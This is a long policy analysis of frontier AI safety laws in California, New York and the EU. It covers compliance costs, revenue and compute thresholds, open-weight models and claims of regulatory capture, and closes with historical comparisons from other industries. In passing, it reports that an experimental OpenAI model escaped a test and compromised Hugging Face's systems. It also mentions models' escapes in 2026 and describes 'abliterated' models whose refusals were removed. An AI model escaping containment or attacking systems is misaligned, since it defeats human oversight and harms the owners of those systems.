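No official list of the companies covered exists yet. New York's should be the first, because the bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the state's new AI office to publish the names of large developers that file disclosure statements. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SB 53 very probably covers xAI too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the revenue of xAI's affiliates counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold.

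Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders disagree about how many models are large enough for the rules to cover. Brookings wrote that no model had yet passed 10²⁶ operations. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three that met California's thresholds when the state wrote the law. Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, has two models above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. The leading companies have since released several generations of models, so the number is certainly higher now. Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance earn enough to count as large developers, but Epoch estimated that their models at that time were well below 10²⁶.

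The European threshold covers a more varied group. Epoch found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold. Mistral and Inflection were start-ups with a small fraction of Google's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch puts at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the same cost per operation, a training run at the European threshold would cost roughly $10 million, which many venture-backed companies could afford.

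### The same bill for two companies

Suppose that writing a safety framework, keeping it up to date and filing the reports costs $1 million a year, whatever the size of the company. This figure is invented. The burden on a company is that cost divided by its annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Burden if every company must comply | Burden if only companies above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
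| $10 million | 10 per cent | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.2 per cent | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| $10 billion | 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Without a threshold, the small company's burden is a thousand times the large one's. A threshold means that only the large company pays, which slightly improves the small company's position. The burden is then heaviest for a company that has just crossed the threshold, at F/T, where T is the revenue threshold, or 0.2 per cent here. The duties would have to cost $25 million a year to take 5 per cent of that company's revenue.

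A company with $10 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would still have to produce the short report and any incident reports. If those cost $20,000 a year, also an invented figure, the company would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them. It might have spent $100 million on the training run.

These sums cover only the cost of complying. A rule can also exclude a developer that could easily afford the paperwork, for example by requiring it to control copies of a model whose weights are already public.

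### What are the real costs?

The published cost figures are forecasts or come from rules on other subjects. The closest official estimate is for a proposed federal rule, under President Biden's executive order, that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divides that total by 15 and gets 333 hours per company. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, or about $100,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists use for lawyers.

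Three trade associations told BIS that its figure was much too low. The chief executive of a crypto payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but her company does not train frontier models. Official estimates do have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

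Rinehart also used an official California assessment of privacy rules, prepared by economists at a consultancy and a state university. After talking to people in industry, they estimated that a company's first privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours, which costs $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart objects that a small business often has nobody to do the work and must hire a consultant, who would charge $17,760 at $148 an hour. Under safety rules too, a small company may pay more than a large one for the same document, so the example above, which assumes equal costs, may understate the cost to small companies. But these privacy rules apply to ordinary businesses throughout California, so the assessment's totals, which run to billions of dollars, are a poor guide to the cost of SB 53.

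Rinehart's own estimates come from asking chatbots to act as compliance officers. AEI reports that for the BIS rule, Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate costs, but ChatGPT's figure is below the official estimate of 333 hours and Grok's is only slightly above it. Chatbots also have no records of how long the work takes. He later applied a similar method to New York's original Act in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*.

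One chatbot document of this kind, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, estimates that compliance takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each year after that. The first-year figure includes 400 to 600 hours for developing the safety protocol, and 600 hours is about 15 weeks' work for one person. The protocol estimate may be low, since Anthropic said its leaders took months to write its first policy. At the lawyers' wage, 2,800 hours cost about $280,000, which is 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 2.8 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, the company at the threshold would pay about 0.6 per cent. The estimate leaves out the safety tests themselves, and a law requiring approval before release would add the cost of delay.

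Two European figures for the cost of compliance circulate widely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces one to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, which put compliance with the AI Act at up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and the other to a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues, which gave a maximum of €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 per cent figure is more relevant to companies whose products fall in the Act's high-risk category. It predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it cannot include what Mistral or OpenAI pays to meet them. For a company with €10 million in revenue, €400,000 would be a serious cost, equal to 4 per cent of revenue.

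Actual spending is lower so far, though the evidence is thin. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people, and 47 per cent said they spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and Europe's data protection law. Most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparing, so the hours may be low only because they had not yet done the work.

### Will small companies stay exempt?

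Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. In its median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Five years of such growth from Grok-3 would give a run of about 10³⁰ operations. A law meant for the frontier would then cover many models far behind it, since a model at the legal threshold of 10²⁶ would use about a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest.

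This is the best reply to the claim that small companies are exempt, but Epoch forecast the number of models, and one company may release several. Its median scenario also assumes that the number of notable models published each year grows by 18 per cent, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records fewer in 2025 than in 2024 and a frontier increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Smaller companies could still pass the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ later, once the leaders have moved far beyond it, but those with revenue of $500 million or less would face only the light duties. Neither state adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, so it erodes too, but more slowly. At 3 per cent inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

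SB 1047 had a better safeguard against falling computing prices because it used a dollar threshold as well as a compute threshold. If prices halved, a $100 million training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, which rose with inflation. New York's original Act had a similar cost test for models, but the amendment removed it. SB 53 relies on a yearly review instead. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still describe frontier models and "well-resourced" developers, but only the legislature can change them.

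Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies avoid revising rules because the procedure has become slow and legally risky, and that rules written for one technology tend to favour established companies. If legislatures are just as slow, the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ because no one revises it.

The problem is more pressing in the EU, where a company of any size that trains a model above 10²⁵ operations takes on the heaviest duties for general-purpose models. Dozens of models had probably passed that threshold by mid-2025. The European Commission can raise it, and whether it does will matter more to small developers than anything in the American laws.

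Legislators could also extend the rules on purpose. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature warns that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say the law's definitions will "likely expand over time". New York's AI office can add reporting requirements without a new vote. So far, however, the duties on large developers have shrunk at least as often as they have grown. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law has none. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, its fines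 of up to $30 million, and its audits, though Illinois later included audits in its own law. Despite these changes, all three states have settled on the same revenue threshold.

### Costs that reach exempt companies

A start-up that is not covered by the law may still depend on a company that is. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, pointed out that SB 53 could affect businesses that use AI for underwriting, credit decisions or fraud detection. If the developer passes on its costs, the effect on prices should be tiny. In the example above, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would recover its $1 million in costs by raising prices by 0.01 per cent, which would add $100 to the bill of a start-up that buys $1 million of access. By comparison, quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, according to the R Street Institute.

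Contract terms could matter more than prices. A developer that must follow its published framework may restrict some uses or ask customers for information, and a small customer has little power to refuse. Start-ups that modify a frontier model also face some legal uncertainty, and Cooley advises them to check whether the New York law covers them. The definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that "the person has used", which suggests that it excludes a company making small changes to someone else's model. But a model's computing total includes its original training run, so a lawyer could argue the opposite. SB 1047 was clearer, since it exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on the changes.

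Investors might hold back now because they expect heavier rules later. The AI Alliance made a similar prediction about New York's original Act, saying it would slow the growth of AI jobs and investment. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups say revenue exemptions don't free them from compliance burdens. It urges lawmakers to look at companies' actual experience but gives no figures for it.

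Total investment in AI shows no sign of falling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of that comes from very large companies, so the total could hide a fall in funding for small developers. Comparing start-ups in California with those in Texas would not settle whether the laws have reduced that funding, because developers can't escape the laws by moving. New York's law applies to any model deployed in the state, and California's has no express territorial limit. A better test would compare funding for start-ups that plan to train frontier models with funding for start-ups that only use them, before and after the laws passed.

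The last of these costs comes from having to comply with different state laws. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's version "another unique state standard". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists differences in reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection, registration and fines. But a company that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, and Cooley thinks one compliance programme for both states is feasible.

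*SCITUS* (2026), a Canadian study using data from 15 organisations, only five of them private companies, gives an idea of the cost of duplication. Organisations that dealt with each jurisdiction separately spent 192 to 256 hours on each AI system across an average of four jurisdictions, and 60 to 70 per cent of their documents' content overlapped. The study proposes a single framework as the remedy, so it may overemphasise the waste. If four American states had laws that overlapped by 65 per cent, a company exempt from all four would pay nothing, while a company covered by all four would pay about twice the cost of complying with one law if it reused its work, and four times if it did not.

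Laws on how businesses use AI are a bigger risk to small companies. California's AB 1018, a 2025 bill on automated decisions about things like jobs and housing, defined its terms so broadly that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* to estimate a cost of $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. His method is no more reliable here, but a bill like this would apply to the small companies that SB 53 does not cover. The opponents of SB 1047 had wanted California to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models, which would have cost most small companies more.

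## Do the rules shut out models whose weights are public?

An exemption for small companies does not protect open release, because a model's openness has little to do with its developer's size. Meta is one of the largest companies and has published some of the most widely used open-weight models, while many start-ups sell only closed products. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and switch it off. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and retrain it. After that, a duty to withdraw the model, monitor its users or take responsibility for modified copies may be impossible to meet, whatever the developer's budget. Such a duty would shut out both Meta and a university laboratory, and companies that sell closed models would gain.

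### SB 1047's shutdown duty and modified copies

The objection that the rules shut out models with public weights applied most sharply to California's SB 1047, which required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. Even the version of 5 June 2024, however, did not require developers to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and "all copies and derivative models", but only on computers that the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster held or controlled. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a licence the developer did not negotiate or grant case by case, which describes a standard open licence.

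The rules on modified copies were harder on open developers. If someone fine-tuned a copy (trained it further on new data), it remained a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computation. The developer of a $100 million model might therefore have had to answer for changes on which someone else had spent up to $25 million. The developer's tests also had to account for experts modifying the model to bring out dangerous abilities.

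The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as the California Legislature passed it in August, dealt with some of this.

| | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Those on computers that the developer or a cluster operator holds or controls, except under standard licences | Those the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone else the responsible developer | More than 25 per cent of the original computation | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million |
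| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" about dangerous capabilities or safeguards | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |

After these changes, the shutdown duty was no obstacle to open release, but the ban on unsafe release still could have been one. A developer could not make a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The required tests had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. An open developer had to show that the model was safe enough without the filters and monitoring that a company with a closed model could cite. This would have become harder as models grew more capable.

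The drafting left some doubt about how far this responsibility went. The August definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excluded a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $100. But the testing duty applied to modifications regardless of cost, and a court would have had to reconcile the two. The developer also had to send the state a statement of compliance every year while the model remained in public use, possibly long after the developer had stopped working on it.

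The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, said after the amendments that its concerns from May remained. It expected start-ups to lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. It did not say which clause would cause this, but the most likely one is the ban on unsafe release.

### The disclosure laws and Europe's partial exemption

SB 53, California's later law, has no exemption for open models, though they hardly need one. The law treats publishing a model for others to copy or modify as a form of deployment, so an open developer must provide the same report as a closed one. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company protects its weights from theft, but this applies only to unreleased weights. No provision requires a developer to withdraw a published model or monitor the people who download it. However, a large developer must follow its own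 framework, so if it plans to publish weights, it should not promise to monitor their use.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. The amendment removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have raised the same problem as SB 1047. The Decoder groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills, and a developer can be transparent about a model even if anyone can download its weights.

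The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer qualifies if its licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

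Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences restrict commercial use or require separate terms for large users. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mistral Medium 3.5, from Europe's best-known open developer, has a modified licence with an exception based on revenue. The model therefore probably falls outside the exemption.

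The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's heaviest duties then apply whether or not the weights are public. Developers who publish their weights can meet most of these duties, though with some difficulty. They can test a model before release and report the incidents they hear about. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the duty to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computation that trained it becomes responsible for the modification.

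One power in the Act is hard to apply fully to a model whose weights are public. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An open developer could take down its own download page and stop offering the model in Europe, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. This power became enforceable only in August 2026.

### Testing a release that nobody can recall

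The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing would affect open developers more than the disclosure laws do. Under Anthropic's June proposal (2026), a government agency could, in extreme cases, require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. A company could not restrict access to weights it had already published, and the proposal does not mention open releases. It warns that theft or secret copying can make an otherwise safe model dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with letting everyone copy the model.

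In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted open and closed models to undergo the same tests, which would determine whether a particular open model was too risky. He also hoped that new training methods might make open models safer.

The same test can still be harder for an open model to pass. An evaluator can reasonably judge a closed model with its safeguards switched on, but must assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards. A missed flaw can also do more harm in an open model. Suppose a test misses a dangerous flaw with probability p, and the flaw then causes harm H each month. The expected harm is pH if the developer of a closed model notices the flaw and withdraws the model after one month, but 24pH if an open model stays useful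 to attackers for two years. With these invented periods, a regulator who would accept the same expected harm from both models would need a test that was one twenty-fourth as likely to miss a flaw in the open one.

How often this would stop a release depends on the law's threshold for blocking a model. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a high one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if a federal judge agreed and a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape could foreseeably soon cause a disaster that did more than $1 billion in damage or killed or badly hurt more than 50 people. Most open models would presumably pass. Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they would let the government block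 training or deployment when a model's capabilities outpace its safeguards. Open models would reach that limit sooner if the law counted only safeguards that users cannot remove.

The June proposal would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Meta would have to test its open models under those rules, while a smaller company could publish an equally capable model without testing it. This exempts small open developers, contrary to the claim that the rules serve large ones. But it also weakens the safety argument for the rules, since a stranger can misuse a small company's weights as easily as Meta's. In his July post, Amodei called for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". A law that applied to literally all of them would fix this weakness but end the exemption for small developers.

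### How dangerous is publication?

Open models let outside researchers study the weights directly instead of relying on the developer's account. They also let many companies offer the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Jeremy Howard argued in a 2023 essay that keeping models closed concentrates power. The argument against open models is that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can reverse the release.

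Both sides are describing the same property of open models, which is that no company can refuse a user's requests. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed models hosted by other companies blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The property that helped Hugging Face defend itself would also help attackers.

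In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the government's main review of whether to restrict models with public weights. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models of the time, but did not rule out later restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. In the example above, H should therefore include only harm that attackers could not have caused by other means. If an equally capable open model is already available, H for the next one may be close to zero.

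The models that the NTIA considered were far weaker than today's, and attackers now use open models. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This shows misuse but not marginal risk, because the hackers might have done as well with a closed model.

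Removing safeguards is also routine. Hugging Face hosts many "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that this adds no new abilities and only stops a model from refusing to use those it has. She doubted that the benefit to security researchers outweighed the harm. Chinese open models may need less tampering. Independent tests found them much easier than American models to trick into ignoring their safeguards, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

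However, open models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in most other work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. That delay is useful if defenders use the stronger closed models to find and repair security flaws in the meantime.

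The delay would help much less in biology. Amodei argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences against it would take years to develop. If he is right, six months' warning is too short. He presented this as a concern to be tested, and he criticised an industry letter for assuming that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

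Chinese developers' behaviour is informative because open release has been central to their success. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai reviewed the model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could cause real harm. These companies have no obvious wish to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from competition, but they do have to please their own government, which had just proposed controls on such technology.

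### What the closed companies stand to lose

Open models have become serious competitors. Mozilla estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, that they trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and the length they could manage doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

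5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is unlikely to hold if part of open developers' progress comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can help a weaker model nearly match a stronger one, but Amodei thinks it cannot help the weaker model surpass it.

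Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. But independent researchers at Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months. Neither figure means that a small company can run a nearly leading model in its office. Mozilla compared models hosted in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. On a widely used index, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leader, while the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's data end on 1 September, and closed developers have released new models since.

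Most of this competition comes from China. Chinese companies built seven of the ten models that developers used most in August on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. Companies that keep their models' weights private still earned 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation, so they have a lot of revenue to lose.

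In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese-made models that endangered privacy or security. One of its reasons was that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data. That risk applies to DeepSeek's own app, but not to a copy of the weights that an American company runs on its own servers. OpenAI later said it did not want to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, and that it was proposing conditions under which other countries could buy American chips.

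This proposal comes closer to what the capture charge predicts than anything else OpenAI has requested, because OpenAI named a competitor and asked the government to keep that competitor's product out. But the proposal was a trade and security measure, not a safety test that OpenAI's models would also have to pass, so it gives little support to the charge against laws like SB 53.

A similar dispute broke out in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-weight developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. The Decoder's *US reportedly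 favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry's public letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Shepard and Eastland report that David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors.

Amodei denied this. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would protect companies like his, but said it would do nothing about misuse, since criminals and hostile states would ignore it. But he asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

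The letter's first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Dell, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, so the dispute was largely between large companies. Small companies also had a stake. Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote their own letter, which cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. A ban would have hurt those founders even though they weren't developing models themselves.

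Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, draws a more limited conclusion from these interests than Sacks does. He told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety. But he said OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums, "don't have huge moats" and need investors to believe in them, so he does not want a "safety cartel" in which they decide which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that the companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices, though she too thought their concern was partly real.

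The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic supported some legal duties in 2024, before Chinese open models posed much of a threat, and its own models' hacking abilities and escapes in 2026 gave it another reason to speak up. Von Thun's argument does not depend on timing, because a conflict of interest calls for independent rule-makers even when the interested party is right. He prefers the EU's approach, in which public law sets the duties for the most capable models, including open ones, so he is not asking for fewer rules.

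Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks that kind of independence is unattainable. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), he argues that the leading companies will capture any rule to slow frontier AI, because only they understand the technology well enough to write it. He proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would destroy the advantage that the leaders are accused of protecting, but it would also mean that the release of a dangerous model could never be undone. Because Gold exempts internal models, companies could still keep their best systems to themselves, which is the concentration of power that Howard feared.

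### Has any rule stopped an open release?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that an AI safety law in force in the United States or Europe has stopped an open release. The nearest case was in 2024, when Meta withheld some models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Press reports traced the dispute mainly to data protection law, and Meta published the weights elsewhere. It is harder to rule out that safety laws have deterred some companies from publishing, because a company that quietly decides against it leaves no record. But Chinese companies kept publishing the weights of leading models through the summer, and Meta, which had pulled back from open release, returned to it in August.

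American policy in 2026 was harder on closed models than on open ones. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most powerful models, and Anthropic took them offline because screening users was too complicated. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that this pushed some customers towards open models, which no government can switch off. In August the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would exempt open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That was a setback for Amodei, who wanted open models tested too. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) confirms that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

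China is now the country most likely to restrict open weights. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the weights of some models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's technical limits as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten. The draft would grant automatic licences for open-source exports and exclude technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The licences were still a proposal in October, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

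In November Alibaba released its new flagship model without the weights. The proposed controls may have influenced the decision, but Alibaba had already kept its best model closed that spring, apparently for commercial reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

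## What did comparable rules do to competition in other industries?

Rules that let an agency refuse companies entry to a market did the most to keep competitors out. America's airline regulator admitted no new major airline in forty years, and the drug law of 1962 seems to have hurt small companies while some large ones gained. The effects of privacy, banking and audit rules were smaller, or are harder to separate from other causes. Large firms fought most of these rules at first, including some that later helped them.

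| Rule | Did large firms want it? | Did it cover small firms? | What happened to competition? | What did the public gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State truck weight limits, early 1930s | Railroads did, to hold back trucks | Yes | Heavy trucks lost business to rail; nobody measured closures | Perhaps safer, less damaged roads |
| Airline entry licences, 1938–78 | Yes | Yes | No new major airline | Little, since safety rules were separate |
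| Federal meat inspection, 1906 | They fought the draft and accepted a cheaper version | Only if they sold across state lines or abroad | Already concentrated; effect unclear | Cleaner plants and inspected meat |
| Proof that new drugs work, 1962 | No | Yes | Fewer new drugs, with small firms hit hardest | Fewer useless drugs |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits, from 2004 | No | The smallest public companies were exempt | Some companies stayed small | More cautious accounts |
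| Dodd-Frank banking rules, 2010 | No | In part | Small banks lost ground faster, but had long been declining | Safer banks, hard to value |
| EU data protection law, 2018 | No | Yes, with minor exceptions | A brief rise in concentration; far fewer new apps | Modest gains in privacy |

### Stigler's trucks and barbers

Stigler tested his theory on two kinds of state rule. The first was the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, as trucks began to take freight from the railroads. He used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

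weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm people) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (share of highways with good surfaces)

As he predicted, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were long, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, argue that a legislature that cared only about road safety might have produced the same pattern, because in a thinly populated state trains carry goods further and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. One of Stigler's examples is harder to explain this way, since a second stop does not make a truck twice as dangerous. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more.

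Even if Stigler was right about the railroads, the rule they obtained bound somebody else, whereas a frontier developer that lobbies for a safety law would have to follow it too.

His second test was occupational licensing. He expected states to license barbers, dentists and others sooner where the occupation had many members and most of them lived in cities, because they could then organise more easily. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese add that states may have licensed an occupation first where it had the most customers to protect. Both tests examined who obtains regulation, not whether a rule drove anyone out of business.

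### Airlines and trucking

Stigler had better evidence on direct control of entry. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 with the airlines' support. A company that wanted to fly between states had to persuade the Board that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could object. By 1971, Stigler wrote, the Board had not allowed any new trunk lines, as the major long-distance airlines were called. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled airlines and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, beyond the Board's control, charged much less for comparable distances.

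Interstate trucking followed a similar course. Stigler reported that applicants sought more than 5,000 new certificates a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while their traffic grew. *Regulation and Economic Performance* reports that after Congress loosened the controls in 1980, rates fell with no noticeable loss in service quality.

These two cases support the claim that regulation can shut out rivals and enrich established firms. But the Board could turn away a safe, competent airline because it thought the market already had enough airlines. Safety certification was a separate requirement, which Congress kept when it abolished the entry controls in 1978. An AI regulator that could refuse a model only if it was dangerous would have less power to protect incumbents than the Board had.

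### Drug approval

Before 1962 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a drug off the market only for safety reasons, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) explains. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked.

Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, published the best-known study of this change in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, less than half of what he predicted. He found little sign that the law had spared patients many useless drugs, and estimated that its net cost to them was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

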